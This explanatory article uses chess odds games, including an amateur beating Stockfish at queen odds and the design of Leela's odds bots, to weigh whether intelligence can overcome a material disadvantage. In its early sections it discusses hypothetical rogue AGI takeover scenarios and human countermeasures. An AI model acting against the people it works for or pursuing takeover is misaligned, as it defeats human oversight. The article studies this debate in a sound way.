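# How far intelligence makes up for a material disadvantage: evidence from chess odds and other games

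## Odds games and the argument about AI

In an odds game, the stronger player accepts a handicap. In chess this usually means starting without one or more pieces, or with less time on the clock. Strong players have long given odds to friends and pupils to make their games competitive, and the handicap that evens the results is a rough measure of the gap in skill. Writers on AI risk have taken an interest in these games because it is otherwise hard to test how large an advantage in intelligence it takes to overcome a given advantage in resources.

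People who agree that AI will become much more capable than humans still disagree about what would happen next, and much of the disagreement is about how far intelligence can make up for a material disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists inside data centres, its main bottleneck will be bodies and infrastructure in the physical world. He expects a rapid economic transformation to remove that bottleneck. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the physical and social world to change more slowly. He points out that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects strong AI to take less time than that but more than a year or two. Cowen was talking about ordinary economic adoption, and an AI acting against people's wishes would be a different case. But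 both forecasts depend on how much power an AI's capability gives it before it has factories, money or soldiers. People who describe a fast AI takeover assume that it gives a great deal. Critics usually reply that a lack of material resources would hold back even a brilliant system for long enough to matter.

Chess is a convenient place to start because both kinds of advantage come with numbers attached.

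### Pieces, clocks and ratings

Chess textbooks value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. The king has no value, since losing it ends the game. Each side normally starts with eight pawns, two knights, two bishops, two rooks and a queen, which total 39 points. At "queen odds" the stronger player starts without a queen, and so has 30 points against 39. These values are a rule of thumb for judging exchanges in an ordinary game and may not predict how hard a handicap is to overcome.

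In Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the engine's handicap against human players rises from a missing knight to a missing queen and both rooks. In some of these games the human also plays White and so moves first, which adds a smaller handicap known as "the move".

The time control is the thinking time each player gets for the game. Players write it as minutes plus seconds added per move, so 3'+2" means three minutes plus two seconds per move, or four minutes and twenty seconds over 40 moves. Bullet games last about one minute a side, blitz three to five, rapid ten or more, and classical an hour or more. The Leela ladder counts games at 1'+1", 3'+1", 5'+3" and 15'+10". Short games generally favour the machine, because people blunder more when they hurry.

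The Elo rating measures a chess player's strength, rising when the player does better than expected and falling when they do worse. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner at around 1000 and a club player at around 1800. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history, peaked at 2882, and the best engines (programs that play the game) are above 3600. The international chess federation, FIDE, awards the title of FIDE Master at 2300, International Master at 2400 and Grandmaster at 2500. The International Master and Grandmaster titles also require strong results in particular tournaments. Anyone who holds such a title is a "titled player".

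Only the difference between two ratings matters. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Take a player who is 200 points stronger. Then −D/400 is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. So the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. At a gap of 400 the ratio of the two players' expected scores is ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies it by ten again. The formula works well for players who are fairly close together. For gaps of a thousand points or more it is an extrapolation, since such players rarely meet and the weaker one almost never scores.

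Ratings are also relative to the pool of players that produced them. A 1600 rating on the website Lichess does not indicate the same strength as a 1600 rating from FIDE, and engine ratings come mostly from games between engines.

Two engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), come up repeatedly in this debate. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) call Stockfish the state of the art, and they used its evaluations of positions from 10 million games to train their own models. Leela is an open-source engine built around a neural network, and its developers have made versions for playing with pieces missing.

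### An amateur against Stockfish

In June 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, described playing Stockfish 14 at several handicaps and counting the wins. titotal was a casual online player who had never studied openings or endgames in any detail, with Lichess ratings of 1200 at blitz and 1600 at rapid. An online converter turned these into roughly 1100 on FIDE's scale. Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549, which is 2,449 points higher. Without a handicap, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million. titotal thought the true chance was lower still, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

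The set-up is easy to repeat. titotal took pieces off the board in Lichess's position editor and then chose the strongest computer opponent on the site, which gave Stockfish one second a move and a search depth of 22 moves.

At queen odds, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten, after blundering away the extra queen. The method was to play safe, leave nothing unprotected, avoid clever tactics and trade pieces at every opportunity. An even trade removes the same value from both sides, so the lead in points stays the same but grows as a share of what remains. The human starts with 39 points to the engine's 30, which is 30% more. Once all the knights and bishops have been traded, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more. If the rooks are traded too, it is 17 to 8, more than twice as much. Trading also simplifies the position, which matters at least as much for a weak player. An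 engine needs pieces to trap other pieces, and with only two rooks and some pawns it can set few traps. Stockfish did win pawns and sometimes a whole piece, but except in the one loss, titotal always had enough material left.

The games at two-bishop odds were closer. Of the four, titotal lost the first and third and won the second and fourth, and found that a small early mistake could eventually lose the game.

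Next, titotal played Stockfish with an extra rook, which textbooks value at only one point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner, shut in behind its own pawns, and is most useful late in the game, when the board has emptied. The extra rook therefore does almost nothing during the opening, and the amateur is in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. By the time titotal could trade pieces and bring the rook out, the engine had usually won back most of the material difference.

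In one of the lost games, titotal was three points ahead, with a rook and an extra pawn against a knight. titotal saw that the engine was threatening a fork (an attack by one piece on two others at once) with its knight, and moved the rook to avoid it. Stockfish gave check with the knight from another direction, which forced the king one square sideways, and then forked the king and rook with a bishop. Only one rook move would have kept titotal's advantage. In the game titotal finally won, a lucky opening made it possible to trade off most of the pieces evenly and reach an ending of knight against knight with two extra pawns.

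| Handicap | Points, human v. engine | Human's extra material | Games | Human win rate | titotal's "equivalent Elo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 39 v. 34 | 14.7% | about 50 | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 39 v. 33 | 18.2% | 4 | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | 39 v. 30 | 30% | 10 | about 90% | about 3900 |

titotal also tried a few games with only a knight missing and lost them all badly.

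The last column is a performance rating, meaning the rating that a set of results would imply given the opponent's. A player who scores 50% against a 3549 engine has performed at 3549, so two bishops lifted an 1100 player to the engine's own level. Put the other way round, 1100 was the break-even rating for that handicap, the rating at which a human scores half the points. (The rook figure looks a little low. A 2% score against 3549 works out at about 2870.)

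The samples are very small, so nine wins in ten games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and two in four with anything from about 15% to 85%. The contrast between the rook and the two bishops is stronger than these ranges suggest. If the two handicaps were equally hard, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 80 tries, and titotal played the rook games last, with the most practice. The engine's rating is less certain, because 3549 is for Stockfish on good hardware with plenty of time, and here it had one second a move on a website. But titotal repeated the queen-odds test with greater search depth and more thinking time, and still won easily.

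### What titotal concluded

titotal was answering a comparison by Robert Miles, whose YouTube videos on AI safety have had millions of views. As titotal reports it, Miles likened humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Going into the details of the fight was pointless, Miles argued, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". There is a good idea in this. A spectator who could not guess a single one of the grandmaster's moves can still say with confidence who will win, and by the same reasoning nobody should feel safe merely because they cannot think how an AI would beat them.

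Miles also expects the gap in ability to be large for another reason. In a 2025 interview with Shapira, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation. Culture changes so much faster than genes that civilisation should have appeared almost as soon as some ancestor was barely clever enough for it. If so, much greater intelligence than ours is possible, and Miles thinks that a system able to solve a very wide range of problems, including social ones, would probably get what it wanted. Miles nevertheless called the danger "very escapable".

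titotal's reply is that the chess comparison leaves out material. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, or Stockfish: "All I need is an extra queen." Anyone who reasons that a clever enough opponent will always find a plan, whatever it lacks, ought to have predicted that Stockfish would beat an 1100 player at queen odds. It lost nine games out of ten. For any task, titotal argues, there is some shortage of resources that no amount of intelligence can make good. titotal has in mind a rogue AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers and has the world's armed forces against it. Humans might also work with a less intelligent AI that they can control, and the two together might defeat a more intelligent one that they cannot.

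This seems logically right even without an experiment. A bare king cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled the player, so some handicap is always enough. The disagreement is about how large the handicap must be, and the experiment gives one estimate, for one engine and one amateur. Someone who shares Miles's view can accept the results of all titotal's games and still believe that humanity's advantage over a superhuman AI would be worth less than a queen, or that an AI would keep quiet until the advantage was gone. The experiment is evidence against treating the outcome of a conflict between humans and AI as obvious before comparing their resources, and titotal claims about that much for it.

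titotal concedes a good deal. The games reveal very little about what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with an AGI. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies would all help the more intelligent side. Against that, titotal notes that the imbalance in resources could be far greater than any handicap in chess. An advantage also helps only a player who knows how to use it: as a child titotal often lost to a much stronger father who was playing without his queen.

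The experiment has met two main objections. One is that Stockfish's developers did not build it to play from behind. It looks for the best move against the strongest defence, whereas Lichess says the odds versions of Leela play for the mistakes that humans make. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025) reports that its author loses to the queen-odds version almost every time. The experiment leaves open how far the threshold would move with an engine suited to the task. The other objection is that chess is too unlike the world for any threshold on the board to carry over, because the world has hidden forces, allies and inventions. It is unclear which of the findings, if any, would hold outside chess.

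## What a missing piece is worth in rating points

titotal's "equivalent Elo" column used a method that works for any handicap. Record a run of odds games, add up the score, and ask what rating difference would predict that score in ordinary chess. Turning the Elo formula round gives

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of the points that the odds-giver scored. Adding D to the opponents' average rating gives the odds-giver's performance rating at that handicap, which is also the break-even rating if the formula holds.

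In January 2025, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who picks the networks and opening moves for the Leela odds bots, reported results for LeelaQueenOdds, the bot that starts without its queen, in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The bot had been playing White in one-minute games against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. In the eleven weeks since its last upgrade, it had won 338 of these games, drawn 50 and lost 58. It scored 363 points from 446 games, or 81.4%, which gives a D of 256. Its opponents averaged about 3100, so it performed at about 3350, close to the 3351 rating of the top human on Lichess's bullet list. If the games were independent, chance could have moved the bot's performance rating by about 40 points either way.

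The other way to find a break-even rating is to fit a curve to games against players of all ratings and find where it crosses 50%. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* did this for most of the handicaps on Lichess. For the smaller handicaps, Lichess had too few players strong enough to beat the bot, so the estimates had to be extrapolated. The author also guessed that all the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high, because people who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap while people who are losing keep trying, and because many players copy the bot's fast pace although they have time to think. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available.

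The break-even rating also depends on which colour the engine plays. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cited a survey of two months of queen-odds games at 3'+2". The break-even Lichess blitz rating was 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black, a gap of 160 points. In ordinary master chess, having White is worth only about 40 points. Kaufman attributed the larger gap to the bot's network, which was trained only on the white side. A break-even rating therefore applies only to a particular engine version, time control and colour.

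### Why a knight is worth more to a master

The usual conversion of 200 rating points per pawn goes back to Kaufman's March 1999 article in *Chess Life*. He searched nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300 for those in which one side kept a particular material advantage for at least three moves, then compared the players' results with their ratings. But the side with less material had often given it up on purpose, for an attack or some other benefit. Kaufman assumed that such benefits made up for half the deficit on average, which in effect doubled the measured value of a pawn. He called this assumption "fair but arbitrary". As a rough check, he reasoned that if White's 40-point advantage comes from being half a move ahead, a whole move is worth 80 points. Opening theory suggests that a pawn is worth about two and a half moves, which also gives 200 points.

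Other methods give different estimates. In the Chess.com thread *piece value*, the engine programmer H. G. Muller wrote that when two equal engines play and one starts a pawn down, the other scores about 68%, which makes a pawn worth about 125 rating points.

Kaufman warned in 1999 that material would be worth less among weaker players and more among grandmasters. In 2008 he put figures on this for a missing knight:

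| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| about 3400 (an engine) | about 2400 (International Master) | about 1,000 points |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
| a slightly better child | an average eight-year-old | perhaps 50 |

Kaufman, then rated about 2400, based the 600-point figure on the many knight-odds games he had played against his students. The rows below it are his judgement. He explains that a material lead helps only a player who can keep it, and the weaker the players, the more likely the one with the extra knight is to blunder a piece back.

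Data on ordinary games support him. *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves* found that players rated 800 to 899 lose at least a pawn's worth of advantage on about a quarter of their moves. That is about ten such mistakes per side in a 40-move game, so a player can easily lose the advantage of an extra knight, which is worth three pawns. Stronger players make far fewer large errors, so they keep more of the starting advantage to the end.

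A comparison of expected scores points the same way. Lichess converts an engine's evaluation into an expected score with the formula

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A three-pawn advantage comes out at 75%, which is what a 192-point rating lead would predict, so each pawn is worth only about 64 points. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* checked the formula against grandmasters' results after they had reached positions with a given advantage. The grandmasters' curve was steeper, because Lichess had fitted its formula to weaker players. The 64 is not strictly comparable with Kaufman's 200, since an engine's evaluation includes the placing of the pieces as well as their number. But the same advantage does seem to win more often in stronger hands.

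This also means that rating points do not simply add up as the handicap grows. A larger handicap makes for an even game only against a weaker opponent, who gets less out of each extra piece. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated in 2024 that each further point of material lowered its piece-odds bot's strength against humans by only about 70 rating points. Humans who give odds seem to lose more. Kaufman writes in *Human odds games* that in fairly quick games he breaks even with an 1800 player at knight odds, a 1600 at rook odds, a 1400 at two knights and a 1000 at queen odds. That is a fall of 800 points from knight to queen odds, compared with about 420 at Leela's rate.

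### Piece values at the start of the game

The textbook values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 also mislead because, Kaufman argues, they are endgame values. A rook needs open files, and there are none at the start of the game. His 1999 statistics already showed that rooks gain value and knights lose value as pawns leave the board. He suggested taking an eighth of a point off a rook for each pawn its owner has above five, so a rook is worth about 4.6 when its owner has all eight pawns.

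In December 2025, in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Kaufman estimated the value of each missing piece in f-pawns. He chose the f-pawn because removing any other pawn opens a line for a piece behind it, which partly compensates for the loss. He put a knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8.

| Missing | Textbook | Kaufman, 1999 (average over a game) | Leela Chess Zero, 2024 | Kaufman, 2025 |
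|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Rook | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.75 | 9 | 8 |

These values help explain why titotal did so much better with two extra bishops than with an extra rook. On Kaufman's list, two bishops are worth almost twice as much as a rook, a difference of three points instead of the usual one.

Kaufman's new values come from experience with one family of engines, so they partly measure how well those engines play without each piece. He reported that Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, although his list makes the two handicaps about equal. He thought this might change once somebody trained a network to play without the rooks.

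### Ratings that cannot be compared

Rating points become a poor measure when the gap is very large. The Elo formula gives the stronger player 99% at a gap of 800 points and 99.5% at about 920. In a 100-game match, drawing one more game instead of winning it can lower the score from 99.5% to 99%, which changes the estimated gap by about 120 points. Ratings may also mislead at smaller gaps. *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, a study for FIDE, found FIDE's ratings "too spread out". Over five years of games at standard time controls, players rated below 1400 did better against 1400-rated opponents than the formula predicted.

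Comparing different rating lists is harder still. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains that results alone cannot determine where a rating scale starts, and can determine the size of its units only if someone fixes the formula first. The ratings of two groups of players who rarely meet can therefore drift apart unnoticed.

The same performance can get very different ratings on different scales. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rates one odds bot, which starts without its queen against an opponent without one knight, on four scales. The same set of games at 3'+1" gave it 2582 in FIDE blitz, 2614 in FIDE classical, 2860 in Lichess blitz and 3036 in Chess.com blitz. Lichess bullet ratings are higher still than Lichess blitz ratings. Subtracting the queen-odds bot's 3350 from Stockfish's 3549 therefore doesn't show that a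 queen is worth 200 points. Bullet ratings also measure a slightly different skill. Uri Blass, who has organised matches between humans and odds engines, considers bullet and normal chess to be different games, partly because moving a mouse quickly doesn't help in a long game.

A rating of 3500 earned against other engines may not predict results against people either. In rapid games reported in the forum thread *Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess to a master?*, the engine Komodo played without a knight and decisively beat another engine, Fritz 11, which was thought to be about as strong as Magnus Carlsen. At the same handicap, it lost all three games to a man of nearly 75 with a FIDE rating of 2114. The first result would put Komodo without a knight above any human, while the second would put it below a FIDE Master. The person who reported the games wondered whether Fritz had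 failed to trade pieces when ahead, but doubted that this fully explained the difference.

### A forecast for a missing queen

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, used the 200-point rule to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It rated AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess engine, at about 3500 and estimated that without its queen the engine would play at about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. The 2,000-point drop implies that a queen is worth ten pawns, close to Kaufman's 1999 figure of 9.75.

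Games played by Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster and three-time US champion, have since provided an approximate test. In January 2025 Kaufman reported that Benjamin topped the LeelaQueenOdds leaderboard with a score of 94%, all in games with 10 minutes per player plus 3 seconds per move. Benjamin's FIDE rating was 2473. A 94% score implies a gap of 478 points, which puts the bot at about 2000.

The post was right that a grandmaster would win reliably, but its formula put the engine about 500 points too low. Against a player rated 1500, Benjamin should have dropped about one point in 270 games, but he dropped six in every hundred against the bot. Ratings estimated from a score this close to 100% are imprecise. A score of 92% would have put the bot at about 2050, and 96% at about 1920. Benjamin was also an unusually hard opponent. He had played hundreds of games against the odds bots, and Kaufman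 says he does better against them than most players with similar ratings. Against a typical player rated 2473, the bot would probably have rated above 2000. Longer games would have lowered its rating.

The forecast would have come closer with Kaufman's newer value for the queen, eight pawns. At 200 points per pawn, that takes a 3500 engine down to 1900. But the closer match may well be luck, since the bots have been improving. An early post by the Leela team, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, gave a queen-odds performance of about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. By December 2024 the team was quoting 2000 to 2700 at the same odds, depending on the time control.

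The formula also fails in the other direction. AlphaZero was an ordinary chess engine, not adapted to playing without a queen, so titotal's opponent, Stockfish, is a closer match for it than Leela's odds bots are. In titotal's games at queen odds, Stockfish performed at a rating of about 720. With only ten games, that estimate is uncertain, but even its upper end is about 1030, far below the forecast of 1500. Kaufman, a human master rated more than a thousand points below Stockfish, expects to break even when he gives queen odds to a player rated 1000. On these rough figures, he gives queen odds at least as well as Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs.

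## Why ordinary engines play badly from behind, and how odds engines are built

Kaufman can compete with Stockfish at giving queen odds because he plays for the mistakes his opponent is likely to make, while Stockfish assumes the strongest reply. That assumption works extremely well in an ordinary game, since an engine that doesn't rely on mistakes still benefits from them. But an engine without its queen can only win if its opponent makes mistakes, and assuming the strongest reply is a poor way to induce them.

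### Searching for the best reply

A chess engine looks ahead by building a tree of positions, called nodes. It starts from the position on the board and tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on. At the ends of the branches, a neural network estimates how the game is likely to end, and the engine works back from these estimates to give each of its possible moves a value.

Stockfish does this by minimax, which values a move by what is left after the opponent's best reply. Suppose an engine is far behind and has two moves to choose from. After a solid defensive move it can expect to score 5%, whatever the opponent does. The other move sets a trap. If the opponent makes a tempting capture, the engine can expect 70%, and if the opponent simply develops a piece, 40%. But a retreat that is hard to spot would leave the engine with 1%. Minimax values the trap at 1%, so the engine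 plays the defensive move. Now suppose that out of ten human opponents six would make the capture, three would develop a piece and one would find the retreat. Against them the trap is worth

0.6 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 1% = 54.1%

which is more than ten times the value of the move the engine chose.

With best play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and the starting position is almost certainly lost for a side without its queen. If it is lost, a perfect minimax search would give every move the same value, and the engine would need some other way to choose. According to Kaufman, a deep search ends up choosing the move that would last longest against an opponent like Stockfish, which may well be one that a human can answer easily.

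Normal games also give a network very little training on such positions, because competent players almost never reach a position in which one side is missing a piece and all the pawns are still at home. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reported that Leela played reasonably without a rook and a knight but poorly without a bishop. A bishop is worth much less than a rook and a knight together, so the size of the handicap was not the main problem. The project later wrote that the network "seemed to hallucinate" missing bishops "back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence. A bishop moves only on squares of one colour, and Leela Chess Zero explains that removing one upsets the balance between the colours long after the opening. The network had learned to judge pawn structures from games where this imbalance hardly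 ever arose so early.

### When more search makes play worse

Leela does not use plain minimax. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one node at a time and values a move by the average of the evaluations found beneath it. To add a node, the search walks down the tree from the current position. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U, a rule known as PUCT, where

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

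Here s is a position and a is a move from it. Q(s,a) is the average evaluation so far after that move, from the point of view of the player to move in s. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from s. P(s,a) is the network's "policy", the probability it gives the move before any search, and c is a constant. U is large for a move that has a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. Early visits therefore follow the policy, and later ones go mostly to the move that has turned out best. When the search ends, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits.

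The search chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule. In a long search, visits concentrate on the reply that is worst for the engine, so the average falls towards the minimax value. The average stays higher in a shorter search because many visits still go to plausible mistakes by the opponent.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how the amount of search affected Leela's win rate at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela won 23.43% of its games when it searched 100 nodes a move and 35.25% at 800 nodes, but only 25.40% at 20,000.

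The engine needs some search to find traps that work. In the example above, a very short search might miss what is wrong with the tempting capture. A longer search finds the punishment, so the engine favors the trap. An even longer search also finds the retreat, so the engine returns to the defensive move. Kaufman gave much the same explanation when another forum member remarked that Leela was using about a hundredth of Joel Benjamin's thinking time in their knight-odds match. Kaufman replied that taking more time would have hurt Leela's play. In his view, the bot does well against people because it does not search much deeper than they can see, so it still tries moves that a stronger opponent would refute.

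### Contempt

The first remedy was a setting that makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Chess programmers call this "contempt" and usually use it to steer an engine away from simple or drawish lines. According to Kaufman, the odds project began when a Leela developer with the username Naphthalin suggested that contempt would make Leela much better at giving odds.

Leela's network estimates separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The version that Leela Chess Zero described in July 2023 adjusts these estimates to suit the players. The user enters a rating and the rating difference between the two sides, and the program uses the rating to work out how accurate the play is likely to be. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* compares this to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings that give the best winning chances.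 Leela then looks for sharper play, and how much sharper depends on the rating difference.

The first public odds bot, which played without a knight, relied on this method. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) describes settings that simulate a game between a 3300-rated Leela and a 2800-rated human. The project had started with a difference of only 250 points, and by early 2024 it had settled on 450. Larger handicaps did not need very different settings, which the project took as a sign that contempt helped mainly by producing sensible openings and avoiding forced exchanges of pieces, however much material was missing. Exchanges help the side that is ahead, as titotal found against Stockfish.

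Contempt is limited because it changes how the engine judges the positions it reaches, but not how the simulated opponent plays on the way there. Leela Chess Zero's developers warned that the search would still find tactics beyond the strength it was supposed to simulate. The trap in the example would still fail, because a long search would still assume that the opponent finds the retreat. Contempt also left the policy unchanged, so the search still looked first at moves suited to an ordinary game, and the developers recommended at least 10,000 nodes for the adjustment to take effect. Raising the setting made the engine more aggressive, and eventually it took excessive risks.

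### Networks trained on odds games

Changing the network itself brought a larger improvement. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the project did this for knight odds. Leela, using contempt and missing a knight, played many games against an engine that imitated strong humans. The developers then trained an existing Leela network further on these games.

The two sides never swapped colours. Lucario6607, who generated many of the later training games, explained why in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread from December 2025. The network learns to play from behind with one colour and to play like a human with the other. Its policy then suggests human moves for the opponent during the search, which helps the engine find moves that people tend to answer wrongly. Its evaluations also estimate how a game between Leela and a human-like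 player would end, instead of a game between two Leelas.

The practice partners came partly from Maia, a research project that trains networks to predict human moves. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reported that Maia predicted the exact move a person played up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for versions of Leela and about 38% for Stockfish. A more recent network from Maia Chess can imitate players at any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600.

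The developer notune trained a network for queen odds using Maia 1900, a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1900 on Lichess. The network rates the starting position without White's queen as completely equal. This is plainly wrong as a judgement of the position, though it may be about right as a forecast of results against the opponents in the network's training games. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, notune warns people not to use the network to analyse normal chess.

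What the bot learned from practising against Maia 1900 also seems to work against much stronger players. In the spring of 2025, the queen-odds bot's break-even rating was 2767, almost 900 points above the players that Maia 1900 imitates. The bot also had a better search method by then, so the network was not the only reason for the high rating. But practising against Maia 1900 would probably have helped much less if strong players made completely different mistakes from average ones.

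Training these networks takes little computing by the standards of the field. Kaufman says each network needs between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and that starting from scratch would take millions. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games. notune says a supporter paid for more than $200 of rented computing for the third version of the queen-odds network. Larger networks still help. In December 2025 the queen-odds bot switched to a larger one that gained about 50 rating points in tests against other bots.

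Kaufman calls the specialised networks much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. They also made contempt unnecessary, needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves, and could handle starting positions with several pieces missing. The networks became familiar with such positions and learned about human mistakes from the same games, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Training a network on odds games between two full-strength engines would help separate the two effects.

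### Node limits and opening books

Searching too deeply was still a problem with the new networks, so the developers stopped the search early. Joshi gives the limits as around 800 nodes a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The limit is lower for larger handicaps because an opponent who is evenly matched with the engine at those odds is weaker and sees less.

Kaufman chose the limits by testing the bots against engines that imitate grandmasters in fast games, with settings that gave each side about an even chance. At knight odds, 15,000 nodes did best, but he chose 20,000 because he thought it much safer to be above the best number than below it. After the bot did poorly on the first day of its match with Benjamin, he raised the limit to 30,000, reasoning that a grandmaster with plenty of time would see more than the test engines did. The bot's results then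 improved against both Benjamin and other people. Kaufman said that luck might have played a part in the match, and that he did not know why 30,000 seemed better against humans in general. Testing against imitation players evidently got the limit roughly right, even though they did not play exactly like people.

A fixed limit also does not adjust to the opponent or the state of the game. The bot has no information about its opponent's strength or remaining time. Kaufman expected it to do better if it searched more deeply once it was no longer losing, because it could then play normal chess. By December 2025 another contributor had implemented the variable limit he suggested.

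The openings needed separate work. The first knight-odds bot added randomness to its first six moves to avoid repeating the same opening. Kaufman now writes and updates an opening book (a list of prepared first moves) for the different handicaps. He also tunes the settings for each new network and runs the bots on his home computers. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes openings with several strange pawn structures, which have nicknames such as the "Hungry Hungry Hippo". Most human players have no experience of these structures, so they have to work out for themselves which plans are good.

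### Search-contempt

In January 2025 Blass objected that a search method was wrong if searching deeper made the engine evaluate its position as losing when in practice it was winning. Blass said a correct method would estimate how likely the opponent was to play each reply and calculate the expected result. Kaufman agreed, but said that nobody had found a better search for odds games. Within hours, another forum member posted a link to Joshi's new version of Leela's search.

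Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits how well the simulated opponent can think. It adds one number to the ordinary search, N_scl, and works as follows:

1. When it is the engine's turn in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U, as before.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search follows the same rule until it has visited that position N_scl times.
3. It then freezes the visit counts. On every later visit it picks the opponent's reply at random, in proportion to the frozen counts, even if one of the replies has turned out to be a terrible mistake.

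For the third step, the probability of reply a in position s is

P(a) = N_scl(s,a) / N_scl

where N_scl(s,a) is the number of visits that the reply had received when the counts froze. If N_scl is infinite, the counts never freeze and the method is the same as ordinary search.

In the earlier trap example, suppose N_scl is 40 and the first 40 visits to the position after the trap went 24 to the capture, 12 to the developing move and 4 to the retreat. The opponent's replies then have fixed probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the search visits the position 960 more times, about 576 visits go to the capture, 288 to the developing move and 96 to the retreat. An ordinary search would give most of them to the retreat once it had found how good that move was. The ordinary search's counts in the table are made up, but they show the usual pattern.

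| Opponent's reply | Engine's expected score | First 40 visits | 1,000 visits, ordinary search | 1,000 visits, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting capture | 70% | 24 | 30 | 600 |
| Developing move | 40% | 12 | 20 | 300 |
| Retreat | 1% | 4 | 950 | 100 |
| **Average value of the trap** | | | **about 4%** | **about 54%** |

The defensive move is worth 5%, so the ordinary search rejects the trap and search-contempt plays it. (For simplicity, the averages use final scores throughout, although the scores from early visits would have been wrong for some replies.) The engine can still search its own moves to any depth, using thousands of nodes to work out how to punish the capture without using them to help the opponent avoid it.

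Joshi's queen-odds test compared the two methods at the same numbers of nodes:

| Nodes per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Search-contempt's results kept improving with more search. If the win rates count draws as half a win, the gain at 800 nodes is about 160 points by the Elo formula, and the gap between the two methods' best results, 35.25% and 81.73%, is about 365 points. The paper does not give the number of games for each figure, but so large a gap would be unlikely to arise by chance in a match of any reasonable length.

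Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, announced in late February that all four standard odds bots were using the method. Joshi reports that they gained about 150 rating points against humans online, and notune gives 200 for the queen-odds bot. Both gains are well below the 365 points in Joshi's test, possibly because human opponents are less predictable than a fixed engine. notune also lists new recommended settings for the queen-odds network, with a limit of 15,000 nodes when the bot has White and N_scl at 40. The old limit was 800 nodes.

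### Exploiting mistakes, and the price of doing so

Game theorists distinguish between equilibrium play, which is safe against the best possible opponent, and exploitative play, which targets the mistakes of a particular kind of opponent. Lichess explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone, but makes no use of an opponent's habits. If the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round if each round is worth one point. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

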